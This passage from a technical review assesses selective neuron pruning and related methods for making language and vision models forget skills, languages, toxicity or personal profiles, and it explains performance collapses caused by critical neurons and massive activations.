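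*Modularity in Transformers* doesn't provide that test, because Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman studied only feed-forward neurons and did not vary dropout. They found that some of the overlap between the neurons selected for different kinds of text was already present in a randomly initialized copy of Mistral 7B, so training, including dropout, can't explain that part of the overlap.

The answer matters for newer models because, as Liu, Bauer and Manning point out, developers generally train large language models without dropout. If Pochinkov and Schoots are right, feed-forward neurons may have little advantage over attention neurons in those models; otherwise, Pythia may be an exception.

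### Ranking across the model or within each layer

A pruning method also needs a rule for how many neurons to take from each layer. It can rank all the neurons in the model together and delete the top 2%, or rank each layer separately and delete the top 2% of each. Pochinkov and Schoots don't state which they did, but the evidence suggests a single ranking. Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman, who used a closely related procedure, describe pruning an equal share of each layer as an extra constraint they added for one analysis. Weights & Biases' *Bpas992's workspace*, a page of logs from Pochinkov's experiments, has one field for the feed-forward threshold and another for the number of deletions in each layer. There would be little reason to record the number for each layer if it were always the same.

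The advantage of a single ranking across all layers is that it prunes the most specialised neurons, whichever layer they are in. Suppose two layers have 1,000 neurons each, with 40 highly specialised neurons in the first and none in the second. Pruning 2% of all neurons with a single ranking removes all 40. Ranking each layer separately removes only 20 of them, along with 20 general-purpose neurons from the second layer, which reduces general ability and leaves half of the specialised neurons in place.

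Scores from different layers may not be comparable, because ε lowers scores more in layers where activations are small. A single ranking across layers may therefore favour some layers simply because their activations are larger. It can also remove so many neurons from one layer that the layer stops working. Ranking within layers avoids both problems, and some other methods do something similar. *SIMU*, for instance, compares each neuron with the highest-scoring one in its own layer.

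A reasonable compromise would be a single ranking across layers, with a limit on how much can be pruned from any one layer. Even without a limit, recording the number of deletions in each layer would be useful, because a sudden concentration in one layer could be an early warning of a collapse.

### Where the specialised neurons are

The evidence on which layers to prune depends on what researchers measure. In *LLM Modularity*, Pochinkov plotted neuron scores for every layer of OPT-1.3B and Galactica-1.3B. In both models, the early attention layers seemed less specialized, and the later ones more specific to either code or general text. Galactica's feed-forward layers differed little from one another after the first few. This is the most direct evidence on layer choice for selective pruning because it uses the same kind of score as the method, but it comes from inspecting plots of two old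 models.

Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman tested whether the neurons selected in a layer have similar input weights. They divided each feed-forward layer of Mistral 7B into 128 equal clusters of neurons with similar input weights, then selected the 3.4% of neurons in each layer that scored highest for a given kind of text. The selected neurons were more concentrated in a few clusters in the early and late layers than in the middle layers. In the image classifier, this concentration was strongest in the early layers. Because they selected the same share of neurons from every layer, the result shows where specialised neurons resemble one another, but not which layers contain the most of them.

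Polysemantic neurons are a reason to avoid pruning early layers. When many features share few neurons, deleting one neuron is more likely to damage something else. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, cites 2023 work that found many features in superposition in early layers and neurons dedicated to high-level features in middle layers. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* estimated the number of features in each part of Pythia-70M. Feed-forward layers had the most features and attention layers the fewest. The number peaked in an early feed-forward layer, fell in the middle of the model and then rose again.

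Useful targets also occur outside the middle layers. The knowledge neurons that attribution found in BERT were mostly in its upper layers, while the neurons that respond to particular people and places in Qwen2.5-7B were mostly in its first six layers. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that most neurons specialise mainly in one function, and that the grouping of neurons by function settles early in training, before the functions of individual neurons do.

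None of these findings comes from deleting equal numbers of neurons from the early, middle and late layers of a language model and comparing how much each deletion harms performance on the forget and retain sets. That experiment would take little compute, since selective pruning needs no training, and would be a much better basis for choosing layers than counts of features or clusters. Until someone runs it on the model in question, there is little reason to restrict pruning to a particular depth.

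### Evidence from image generators

In *Forget-It-All*, Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026) compared pruning targets directly, but in Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. Their method deletes individual weights, which they call neurons. It scores each weight by multiplying together its size, the strength of its input, and how closely that input matches the output it feeds. It then compares the scores for prompts with and without the unwanted concept.

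One experiment made the model forget ten kinds of object at once, such as golf balls and churches, and used an image classifier to check how often they still appeared. A separate experiment removed nudity and used a detector to count exposed body parts. The CLIP score measures how well images match ordinary captions, and higher is better. Cross-attention connects the image to the prompt, while self-attention connects parts of the image to one another. Key weights help determine where a head attends.

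| Weights pruned | Objects still recognised (%) | CLIP score, object test | Nudity detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 31.42 | 743 |
| Feed-forward, first matrix | 7.0 | 27.82 | 56 |
| Feed-forward, second matrix | 1.9 | 29.46 | 32 |
| Cross-attention, values | 73.4 | 30.83 | 240 |
| Cross-attention, keys | 38.9 | 29.74 | 126 |
| Self-attention, values | 80.8 | 30.91 | 190 |
| Self-attention, keys | 78.4 | 30.72 | 205 |

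Pruning the second feed-forward matrix, which corresponds to W_out, gave better forgetting and better image quality than pruning the first. Most of the attention results are harder to judge, because pruning those components caused less forgetting but also less damage. The cross-attention keys give the fairest comparison, because pruning them resulted in about the same image quality as pruning the second feed-forward matrix (29.74 against 29.46), but the objects remained recognisable twenty times as often.

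The inputs to the second matrix are the activations of the feed-forward neurons, while the inputs to the first are coordinates of the running vector that every layer shares. Scores for the second matrix can therefore reflect how individual neurons specialize, which may be why it worked better. Cutting one of its weights also removes only part of a neuron's output. Selective pruning doesn't require choosing between the matrices, because it deletes a neuron's weights in both, but the result matters for methods that prune or dampen single weights in language models.

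Deng and colleagues also compared three selection rules, which took the top weights feeding each output, the top weights in the whole layer, or only the weights in both groups. The combined rule left 1.9% of objects recognisable, compared with 2.4% and 2.8% for the single rules, but image quality was slightly worse. This is odd, because at the same settings the combined rule can't select more weights than either single rule, so one would expect it to forget less and preserve more. The differences are small, and all three rules rank weights within a layer, so the comparison doesn't show whether ranking across the whole model would work better.

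## Skills and domains that have been removed

### Coding

Pochinkov and Schoots tested selective pruning mainly on removing coding ability. They used RoBERTa and three sizes each of OPT, Galactica and Pythia, which ranged from about 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In every model, they deleted 2% of the feed-forward neurons per round for 50 rounds and tracked accuracy on code and general text.

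In OPT-6.7B, accuracy on code had fallen by about 35% when accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%, and by about 80% when general accuracy had fallen by 20%. These are relative drops. A model that starts at 70% on code and 51% on general text, as OPT-1.3B does, would be at about 46% and 49% after the smaller drops. It would then predict code almost as well as general text, so its coding ability would be damaged but far from gone. After the larger drops, it would be at 14% and 41%, which is much closer to removal but a large loss of general accuracy. Pruning also becomes less selective as it continues. Each 1% drop in general accuracy comes with a drop of about 7% in code accuracy at first, but only about 3% later.

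Perplexity shows a similar pattern. In the same model, it rose 64-fold on code while doubling on general text. Measured by the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average penalty per token, the damage to code was six times as large. But doubling is still a large increase for general text. For comparison, OPT-1.3B has well over 1.5 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Large, and their perplexities on Wikipedia text (16.7 and 18.0) differ by less than 10%.

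Pochinkov and Schoots cite a method that removed medical records from a classifier, with a drop of 3% on the forget set and 1.5% on the retain set. Selective pruning does far better by that standard, though the comparison may not be fair, because a model that had never seen the records might still classify most of them correctly. A small drop on the forget set can therefore be a success when the goal is to remove individual records, even though it would be a failure when removing a skill.

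Pruning was less selective in the smaller models and in Pythia. It also removed general text prediction while preserving code, so some neurons matter more for prose and others for code. All these models are from 2023 or earlier. Li and colleagues later used selective pruning as a baseline on Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, with code and school mathematics as the competing skills, and found that it could harm general ability.

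### Python against other code

Python was harder to separate from code in general than code was from general text. This may be partly because Pochinkov and Schoots's Python dataset is a subset of their code dataset, which covers many languages. They describe filtering code out of the Pile and birds out of the other image classes, but they don't describe filtering Python out of the code dataset.

An overlap of this kind limits both the scores and the results. If Python makes up a share p of the retain set, a neuron's importance there is

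Importance(code) = p · Importance(Python) + (1 − p) · Importance(other languages)

A neuron that is active only on Python therefore scores 1/p, ignoring ε, which is the highest possible score. If Python made up a tenth of the mixed code, for example, the maximum would be 10, and a model that lost all its Python and nothing else would still lose roughly a tenth of its accuracy on that code.

An overlap of a tenth would still allow a gap of 90 points, though, so overlap can't be the whole explanation. Python also has much in common with other languages, so the highest-scoring neurons are probably tied to Python's own conventions, such as "def" and "self". Deleting those leaves the shared skill in place, and further pruning has to remove neurons that the model uses for all the languages.

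### Toxicity

The toxicity experiments used Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with toxicity ratings from 0 to 1. Pochinkov and Schoots compared activations on comments rated 0.8 or higher with activations on comments rated 0.2 or lower. To test a model, they had it continue the prompt "I don't care if this is controversial" 1,000 times and used a classifier to score the continuations. They followed the procedure from earlier work on task arithmetic and quoted its figures for GPT-2 Large, but their own measurements of the unedited model differed from those figures.

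| GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs (%) | Mean toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before task arithmetic | 4.8 | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| After task arithmetic | 0.8 | 0.01 | 16.9 |
| Before pruning | 3.5 | 0.08 | 18.0 |
| After pruning 6.5% of attention neurons | 0.3 | 0.02 | 18.5 |

Pruning removed 91% of the toxic outputs and task arithmetic removed 83%, but task arithmetic reduced the mean toxicity score slightly more (83% against 75%). The result is best read as a tie, because the starting points differ and the gap in final rates could easily be chance. Pruning left three toxic outputs (0.3%) and task arithmetic left eight (0.8%). A tie is still a good result for pruning because it has no training step.

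In OPT-1.3B, deleting 0.5% of the attention neurons cut toxic outputs from 1.5% to 0.1%, while perplexity rose from 16.7 to 17.7. Llama-2-7B rarely produced toxic text in response to the usual prompt, so Pochinkov and Schoots switched to "I swear, I just don't know if". Deleting 0.5% of its feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of its attention neurons in a single step cut toxic outputs from 1.5% to zero and mean toxicity from 0.06 to 0.03, while perplexity rose only from 7.90 to 7.94.

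The same edit lowered Llama's score on MMLU from 33.6% to 33.0%. The questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. If the model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4, which means that k fell from 11.5% to 10.7%. The model lost about 7% of what it demonstrably knew. Because the unedited model scores so close to chance, losing all of that knowledge would have lowered its score by less than nine points, so a small drop can reflect a lot of damage. The small change in perplexity is better evidence that the edit was mild.

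The experiments also tested each model on only one prompt, and the unedited models rarely produced toxic text in response. The results therefore show that pruning can make rare toxic output rarer, but not that it prevents a model from producing toxic text when a user tries hard to elicit it, or that it removes any knowledge of what an insult is.

### Image classes

Pochinkov and Schoots also made vision transformers forget 56 kinds of bird while retaining the other ImageNet classes, and found the two groups easy to separate. In their CIFAR-100 experiment, which removed rockets and mushrooms, selective pruning gave results close to those of both dampening and retraining. The four other methods in the comparison, all of which involve further training, left accuracy on the other classes between 83.7% and 87.6%, about two to six points lower than pruning did.

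Some of the other methods also failed to remove the class. Fine-tuning on the retained classes alone left accuracy at 60.1% on rockets and 70.8% on mushrooms, so a network doesn't quickly lose a class just because it is no longer trained on it. Pruning came closer to retraining than any other method on the membership inference attack for rockets, but not for mushrooms.

A class is an unusually convenient target for unlearning. The labels define it exactly, the classifier has a single output for it, and a model retrained without it scores zero on it, so success is easy to recognise. An edit can succeed by blocking the route to that output, even if the network still recognises a rocket's shape, whereas coding has no single output to block.

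### Languages

Languages are more like coding, since each is a broad ability with plenty of text to represent it. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons responsible for individual languages in Llama 2, BLOOM and other models. They were studying how models handle several languages rather than trying to make them forget one, but their main experiment was to switch these neurons off.

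Their score, language activation probability entropy, compares all the languages at once. For each neuron, let p_k be the share of tokens in language k on which its activation is above zero. Dividing each p_k by the sum over all languages gives shares q_k that add up to 1, and the score is their entropy:

H = −Σ q_k log q_k

The entropy is low when one or two languages account for most of a neuron's activity, and highest when the neuron is equally active in all of them. Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text for each of seven languages and selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. They also required a neuron to be active often enough in at least one language, which in Llama-2-70B meant on more than 51.5% of tokens. The next table uses four invented neurons to show why they added this requirement.

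| Neuron | Chinese | Japanese | Each of five others | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese only | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Chinese and Japanese | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| All languages | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.95 |
| Almost silent | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The activity threshold excludes the almost silent neuron, which has the lowest entropy for the same reason that a barely active neuron can rank first in a forget-retain ranking without ε.

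When Tang and colleagues set the selected neurons' activations to zero, perplexity rose mainly in the language those neurons were selected for. Selecting neurons by mean activation instead of frequency caused more interference between languages. In selective pruning, by contrast, mean absolute activation was the most reliable measure, which suggests that the best measure depends on the task.

They also had Llama-2-70B answer general questions in six languages and used GPT-4 to rate the answers from 1 to 10. The intact model's ratings ranged from 2.86 in Japanese to 4.30 in Chinese. The table gives the change in each rating. The rows show which neurons they switched off, and the columns show the language of the questions.

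| Switched off | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.16 | −0.17 | +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Chinese | −1.84 | −0.63 | −0.55 | −0.06 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| French | −0.61 | −1.69 | −1.22 | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.10 |
| Spanish | −0.79 | −1.62 | −1.50 | −0.56 | −0.82 | −0.30 |
| Vietnamese | −0.37 | −1.00 | −1.02 | −0.96 | −0.57 | −0.12 |
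| Indonesian | −0.63 | −1.09 | −0.84 | −0.49 | −1.32 | −0.06 |
| Japanese | −1.09 | −0.50 | −0.44 | −0.21 | −0.79 | −1.02 |

Switching off a language's neurons, roughly 0.2% to 0.3% of the model's total, lowered that language's rating by 1.39 points on average. The other languages also lost 0.63 points on average, while random deletions made almost no difference overall. The damage to other languages was worst between related ones. French lost 1.62 points without the Spanish neurons, almost as much as the 1.69 it lost without its own. Chinese and Japanese also affected each other, and about a quarter of their neurons overlapped. Tang and colleagues think this is because the two languages share characters.

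The neurons are concentrated at the two ends of the network. In Llama-2-70B, the second layer has about 7,000 of them, layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and each of the last four layers has more than 1,000. Tang and colleagues found that the model's internal representations of the same text in different languages are most alike in the middle layers. They propose that the early layers convert each language into a shared representation and the late layers turn it back into words.

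If they are right, deleting these neurons removes the ability to read and write a language, while what the model learned from texts in that language may survive in the middle layers. In one of their examples that fits this, the model without its neurons for Simplified Chinese still answered a question about climbing Everest, but in a jumble of Traditional characters and English. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses the same entropy score and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

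The neurons also influence which language the model writes in. When Tang and colleagues raised the activations of a language's neurons to their usual level for that language, the share of answers in the right language rose from 40% to 99% for Indonesian and from 60% to 97% for Vietnamese. Some of the drops in the table may therefore reflect answers in the wrong language rather than a loss of understanding. Perplexity can't distinguish the two, because it measures how well the model predicts words in the language, not how well it understands them. A better test would be to ask questions in the deleted language and accept answers in English.

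English would be hard to remove this way. Only 836 neurons in Llama-2-70B qualified as specific to English, compared with about 5,000 to 6,200 for each of the other languages. Tang and colleagues suggest that a model trained mostly on English needs fewer specialized neurons for it. Alternatively, the model may use its English neurons for every language, which would give them high entropy.

Later researchers have criticised the score. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that it counts a neuron as language-specific even if several languages share it, provided the entropy is low enough. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) keeps the score but varies the share of selected neurons from 1% to 5%. A more basic problem is that the score depends only on whether an activation is positive. A neuron that stays near 0.2 on French and near 5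 on Spanish is active on every token of both, so its entropy doesn't distinguish them. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) therefore measures how much the full distributions of activations overlap. With p and q as the densities for two languages, the shared area is

overlap = ∫ min(p(v), q(v)) dv

This measure is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for completely separate ones, as in the French and Spanish example. Like the KL divergence, it doesn't show which language activates the neuron more, so a method for deleting neurons would need a second measure for that.

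Li and colleagues tried to make Llama-3-8B forget languages. They used seven languages from a question-answering dataset and tried to remove one at a time while keeping the rest. Besides Neuron Adjust, they used a method called Key Space Detection, which records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each neuron's activation on the forget set. If every activation in a layer later falls within μ ± ασ, where α sets the width of the range, the model stops and returns a fixed message that the query is not valid. Across most of their tasks, including mathematics and coding, this lowered performance on the target skill by more than 80%, and performance on other skills and general knowledge by less than 10%. This is a better trade-off than selective pruning achieved on code, but the model only refuses to answer, and anyone who removes the check can restore the ability. They didn't test selective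 pruning on languages, so how it compares there is unknown.

### Profiles of people in vision-language models

Liu and colleagues applied neuron pruning to knowledge about individuals. Their method, modality-aware neuron unlearning (MANU), is meant for models that take both images and text. Other methods often make such a model forget a person when given a photograph but not when a text question names the person. The researchers used LLaVA-1.5-7B and Idefics2-8B, which had been fine-tuned on invented profiles. The table gives percent accuracy on multiple-choice questions after they tried to remove a tenth of the profiles. The retain set consists of other invented profiles, and the celebrities are real.

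| Neurons pruned | LLaVA, forget | LLaVA, retain | LLaVA, celebrities | Idefics2, forget | Idefics2, retain | Idefics2, celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.15 | 46.68 | 51.80 | 54.48 | 47.52 | 52.75 |
| 2% | 38.36 | 44.89 | 48.02 | 36.49 | 43.95 | 50.81 |
| 5% | 37.79 | 41.60 | 45.04 | 35.11 | 39.63 | 49.10 |
| 10% | 34.81 | 34.22 | 43.10 | 30.24 | 35.77 | 48.87 |

Pruning the first 2% of neurons produced most of the useful forgetting. In LLaVA, this lowered scores by 10.8 points on the forgotten profiles and 1.8 on the retained ones. Increasing pruning from 2% to 10% lowered scores by another 3.6 points on the forgotten profiles but 10.7 on the retained ones, so the model then scored slightly worse on the retained profiles than on the forgotten ones. Idefics2 showed the same pattern, but less strongly.

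At 2%, pruning compared well with training-based methods. Negative preference optimization left LLaVA with 47.40% accuracy on the forgotten profiles and 44.81% on the retained ones, so it forgot much less than pruning did and preserved no more. Liu and colleagues also tested pruning with the photographs shown from a different camera angle and the questions reworded. Accuracy on these versions of the forgotten profiles fell from 47.41% to 37.24%, about the same drop as on the originals. Unlike many of the knowledge neurons in Llama 3, the edit was evidently not tied to particular wordings.

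Even so, much of the knowledge remained. On fill-in-the-gap questions, which leave less room for guessing, LLaVA's accuracy on the forgotten profiles fell only from 26.97% to 19.44%. Liu and colleagues call the work preliminary and say it still needs testing against attacks. They also didn't compare MANU with plain selective pruning, so it is unclear whether MANU's more complicated scores are an improvement. The models had learned the profiles recently, by fine-tuning, so the results may not apply to knowledge from a model's original training.

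### LLM-Eraser and smaller models that forget

LLM-Eraser, published in 2025, is a method for making a language model smaller while removing certain knowledge from it. According to *PruneForget* (Tai, Zheng and Yeh, 2026), the method builds unlearning into pruning by removing weights tied to the unwanted knowledge. It also pushes the model's predictions on the forget set towards a uniform distribution, in which every answer is equally likely. Selective pruning, by contrast, sets no target for these predictions.

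Tai and colleagues found that LLM-Eraser works poorly when applied directly to vision models. Their alternative scores groups of linked weights by

S = √(G_forget / (G_retain + ε))

G_retain is the squared size of the gradient of the ordinary loss on the retain set. G_forget is the same quantity for a loss that measures how far the model's predictions on the forget set are from uniform. The score is a forget-retain ratio that uses gradients instead of activations, so it measures effect on these losses rather than activity. *PruneForget* uses this score to choose what to prune, but it also trains the model to forget before and after pruning, so its results can't be credited to the pruning alone.

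Tai and colleagues report better results than LLM-Eraser, but one of their main tests, forgetting a random tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, is weak. A model retrained without those images misclassified 6.03% of them. A model that was only compressed, with no unlearning step, misclassified 5.15%, and it differed from the retrained model by an average of only 0.43 points across three measures. Since a model can score this well without unlearning, the test does little to show which method forgets best. LLM-Eraser's failure on vision models also doesn't show how well it works on the language models it was built for.

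### What makes a target separable

How much removing a skill or domain harms other abilities depends heavily on what it has in common with the retain set. Birds were easy to separate from other objects, and code from general text, but Python was hard to separate from other code, and French from Spanish. Shared form may matter as much as shared content. Chinese and Japanese have very different grammars, yet their neurons overlap, probably because of their writing systems. This suggests that dangerous knowledge will be hard to remove, since a text about making a pathogen more infectious uses much the same vocabulary as a text about vaccines and mostly lacks the differences that made code easy to separate.

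Larger models seem easier to edit. Pochinkov and Schoots found that skills were harder to separate in smaller models, and Tang and colleagues found that neurons in larger models were more likely to be specific to a single language. A larger network has more neurons to divide among its tasks, which would explain both results, though neither experiment tested that explanation.

The forget set must also represent the ability to be removed. Pochinkov and Schoots name this as a limitation, because people will often want to remove an ability for which no dataset exists. They hope to apply the method to manipulation, but a manipulative message may differ from an honest one only in the writer's intentions or in facts that the text doesn't mention. When a dataset does exist, its contents determine what the edit removes. The toxic comments in Civil Comments were those with the highest toxicity ratings,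 so the highest-scoring neurons may respond to open abuse but not to polite hostility.

Ranking neurons always produces a top 2%, even if the two datasets are random halves of the same text, so the ranking alone doesn't show whether the forget set is a poor one. A simple check would be to split the retain set in half, score one half against the other, and see how high the ratios get by chance. If the forget set doesn't produce clearly higher ratios, there are no neurons specific to it for pruning to remove.

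## What pruning costs the model's other abilities

Selective pruning can gradually reduce a model's other abilities because some neurons are polysemantic and serve both the retain set and the forget set, so deleting each one removes a little general ability. The loss per deletion grows as the most specialised neurons run out, which is why each further drop in OPT-6.7B's coding ability came with a larger drop in general accuracy. Performance can also collapse suddenly when pruning deletes a few neurons that are necessary for processing every kind of text, and this damage depends much more on which neurons are deleted than on how many.

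### The collapse of Llama-2-7B

In Pochinkov and Schoots's toxicity experiments, Llama-2-7B collapsed after two rounds of pruning. Each round deleted 0.5% of the model's 352,256 feed-forward neurons, or about 1,760. Its final perplexity was more than 100,000 and its MMLU score was zero, both worse than guessing. A model that gave each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of 32,000 and get about a quarter of the MMLU questions right.

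Pruning attention alone did not cause this harm. Pochinkov and Schoots suspected that the cause was feed-forward neurons with very large activations that interact with layer normalization, the rescaling of the residual stream before each block. They did not test this, but other research makes it plausible.

Llama's version of the rescaling divides each coordinate x_i of the residual stream by the root mean square of all d coordinates, then multiplies it by a learned constant g_i:

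x̂_i = g_i · x_i / √((1/d) Σ x_j²)

One huge coordinate therefore shrinks all the others. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found such coordinates in many models. In Llama-2-7B, they are coordinates 1415 and 2533, which become huge only at the first token of a text and at the first full stop or line break. The two largest values vary little from one text to another and average about 2,557 and −1,507, compared with a median size of 0.2.

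Suppose a token has these two values and its other 4,094 coordinates all have a size of 0.2. The root mean square is about 46, so, ignoring g_i, normalization shrinks the ordinary coordinates to 0.004 and the two massive values dominate the vector. Without the massive values, the root mean square would be 0.2 and the ordinary coordinates would be 1, about 230 times as large. Attention heads in later layers depend on the shrunken version. They give most of their attention to the tokens with massive activations and get nearly the same vector from them whatever the text, so these tokens provide a constant term that the rest of the model relies on.

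Sun and colleagues tested this by changing the massive activations in the layer where they first appear. Zeroing four of them in Llama-2-7B made perplexity infinite and lowered average accuracy on five sets of questions from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting those four to their average values or zeroing four typical activations had almost no effect.

### From massive activations to single neurons

Massive activations are in the residual stream, whereas selective pruning deletes neurons inside the feed-forward layers. *House of Cards* (2024) connects the two by tracing the massive activations in Llama-3-8B to the middle of an early feed-forward layer, from which the residual stream carries them forward. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that they also emerge in a single layer in Qwen3-4B and then remain stable, even though that model has no special start-of-text token.

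The best candidate for the critical neuron in Llama 2 is one that carries a "super weight". Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that deleting a single such weight can raise perplexity about a thousandfold and reduce accuracy to guessing. Apple's published list of these weights includes one in the second layer of Llama-2-7B, which connects feed-forward neuron 7890 to coordinate 2533 of the residual stream, one of the two coordinates with massive activations. The one in Llama-2-13B is in the fourth layer and feeds coordinate 4743, the same layer and coordinate where Sun and colleagues first saw massive activations in that model. Deleting neuron 7890 would delete its super weight too. Pochinkov and Schoots don't list the neurons they deleted, but deleting this one alone could explain the collapse.

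*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed the effect in five models. In OLMo-7B, zeroing the super weights raised perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on a set of four-option science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A multiple-choice test can therefore miss a collapse obvious from perplexity. In five other models, zeroing weights chosen by size alone had no measurable effect, so finding the critical weights also requires looking at activations.

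In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched for critical neurons in 21 models. They added noise to the input, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and switched them off one by one until perplexity rose at least tenfold. The table gives some of their results on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Neurons switched off | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
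| Gemma-2B | 9 | 12.58 | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5 | 10.88 | 1.5 million |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3.9 million |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 28 | 9.36 | 807 |

In a 70-billion-parameter model, the probability of "Paris" as the capital of France fell from 0.74 with one critical neuron off to 0.46 with two, then collapsed to 0.000005 with three. Most of the critical neurons were in the outputs of feed-forward layers near the beginning and end of the network, which fits with Pochinkov and Schoots seeing no collapse when they pruned only attention. These neuron counts don't carry over directly to selective pruning, because Qin and colleagues appear to count a layer's output coordinates as neurons, rather than the units in its middle.

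Other kinds of model have the same weakness. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that a vision-language model collapsed when four specific neurons were switched off, two in the second layer and two in the second-to-last. Switching off four random neurons did almost nothing. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B makes its output repetitive and uninformative.

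### How a critical neuron can get a high score

A neuron that behaves the same way on all text should have a forget-retain score of about 1 and be safe from early deletion. But differences in the length of the texts can raise its score. Suppose a neuron fires at a fixed value h on the first token of every text and is otherwise silent. Its mean absolute activation is h divided by the average length of the texts, so its score (ignoring ε) is

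Score = average length of retain texts / average length of forget texts

If toxic comments averaged 40 tokens and civil ones 80, this neuron would score 2 even if it had nothing to do with toxicity. It is unknown whether this happened in Llama 2, but cutting all texts to the same length would rule it out.

A more general precaution is to record each neuron's largest activation and exempt neurons with extreme values from pruning. Replacing a critical neuron with its mean would not be a good alternative. If the neuron's activation is 1,000 on one token in every thousand and zero on the rest, its mean is 1. Folding that mean into the layer's output bias would add a small, unneeded contribution at the other 999 tokens and still remove 99.9% of the neuron's contribution at the token where it is active. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by restoring the average values only at the tokens where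 massive activations occur.

### Removing maths but not code

Li and colleagues found an even more abrupt failure when they used selective pruning as a baseline for their own methods. They used MBPP, a set of short Python problems, for coding and GSM8K, a set of school word problems, for maths. Each served as the forget set in one experiment and the retain set in the other. Pruning removed maths while preserving code. But when they tried to remove code and preserve maths, the model produced nonsense even after losing only 0.01% of its neurons, which would be about 46 feed-forward neurons in Llama-3-8B.

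They suggest that coding and maths share neurons. Sharing probably plays a part, but it doesn't explain well why so few deletions did such severe damage. Pochinkov and Schoots removed 2% of the feed-forward neurons per round, 200 times the 0.01% deleted in this case, yet described the decline in their main experiments as fairly continuous. One or more critical neurons among that 0.01% would explain the nonsense better.

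That would also explain why only one direction failed. Swapping the datasets inverts the ratio, so a neuron with a mean absolute activation of 2 on code and 1 on maths scores 2 when code is the forget set but only 0.5 when maths is. The same critical neuron could be near the top of one pruning list and near the bottom of the other. This is a conjecture, because Li and colleagues don't identify the neurons they deleted, but repeating the experiment without pruning neurons that have extreme activations could test it.

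### Neuron Adjust

Li and colleagues proposed two alternatives that leave the weights alone and intervene while the model is running. The first, Neuron Adjust, changes a neuron's pre-activation, the number that goes into the activation function σ (in a gated layer, the output of W_gate). It has four steps:

1. Run the model on both datasets and record the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's pre-activation. Call them μ_f and σ_f for the forget set, and μ_r and σ_r for the retain set.
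2. Select the neurons with the largest difference μ_f − μ_r. In the maths and code tests, this was 0.5%, 1.5% or 3% of them.
3. While the model is in use, treat the two sets of values as bell curves and calculate the density of the current value v under each, p_f and p_r. If p_r is at least as large as p_f, leave v unchanged.
4. Otherwise, with probability p_f / (p_f + p_r), replace v with a new value v′:

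v′ = 2μ_r − (σ_r(v − μ_f)/σ_f + μ_r) = μ_r − σ_r(v − μ_f)/σ_f

The expression in the first pair of brackets moves v to the matching position in the retain distribution. Subtracting the result from 2μ_r reflects it around the retain mean, and Li and colleagues describe this reflection as a penalty. A value one standard deviation above the forget mean therefore ends up one standard deviation below the retain mean. In the invented example below, the forget values have a mean of 2 and the retain values a mean of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1.

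| Current value | Forget density | Retain density | Chance of replacement | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.130 | 0.352 | 0% | – |
| 1.5 | 0.352 | 0.130 | 73% | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 0.242 | 0.004 | 98% | −1.0 |

Adjusting neurons is gentler than deleting them because a polysemantic neuron still works normally whenever its value looks typical of the retain set. In tests on Gemma-2B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, adjusting more neurons caused more forgetting with little effect on MMLU scores, but it slightly reduced coding ability when coding was the skill to keep.

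The method worked less well for closely connected skills. In Llama-3-8B, it removed English, Spanish or Hindi with fairly little damage to other languages, but removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic caused large losses in at least one other language. This may be partly because the method treats every neuron separately. A question unrelated to either dataset can give some neurons values more typical of the forget set than the retain set, and the method will then change them.

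### Key Space Detection

The second method is Key Space Detection, the filter that Li and colleagues also used to block languages. Unlike Neuron Adjust, it uses the values of all the neurons in a layer together, taken after the activation function and gating. The model refuses to answer if every neuron's activation falls within μ ± ασ, a range around that neuron's mean on the forget set. Li and colleagues check only the last feed-forward layer.

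In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, a box built from maths questions contained nearly all of them at α = 15. Between 15 and 20, it contained all the maths questions and none of the coding questions, and above 20 it began to include a few coding questions. If the layer's 14,336 activations were independent and followed bell curves, α = 5 would be enough to include about 99% of the maths questions. The box has to be wider because real activations evidently have many more extreme values, and a single one puts a question outside it.

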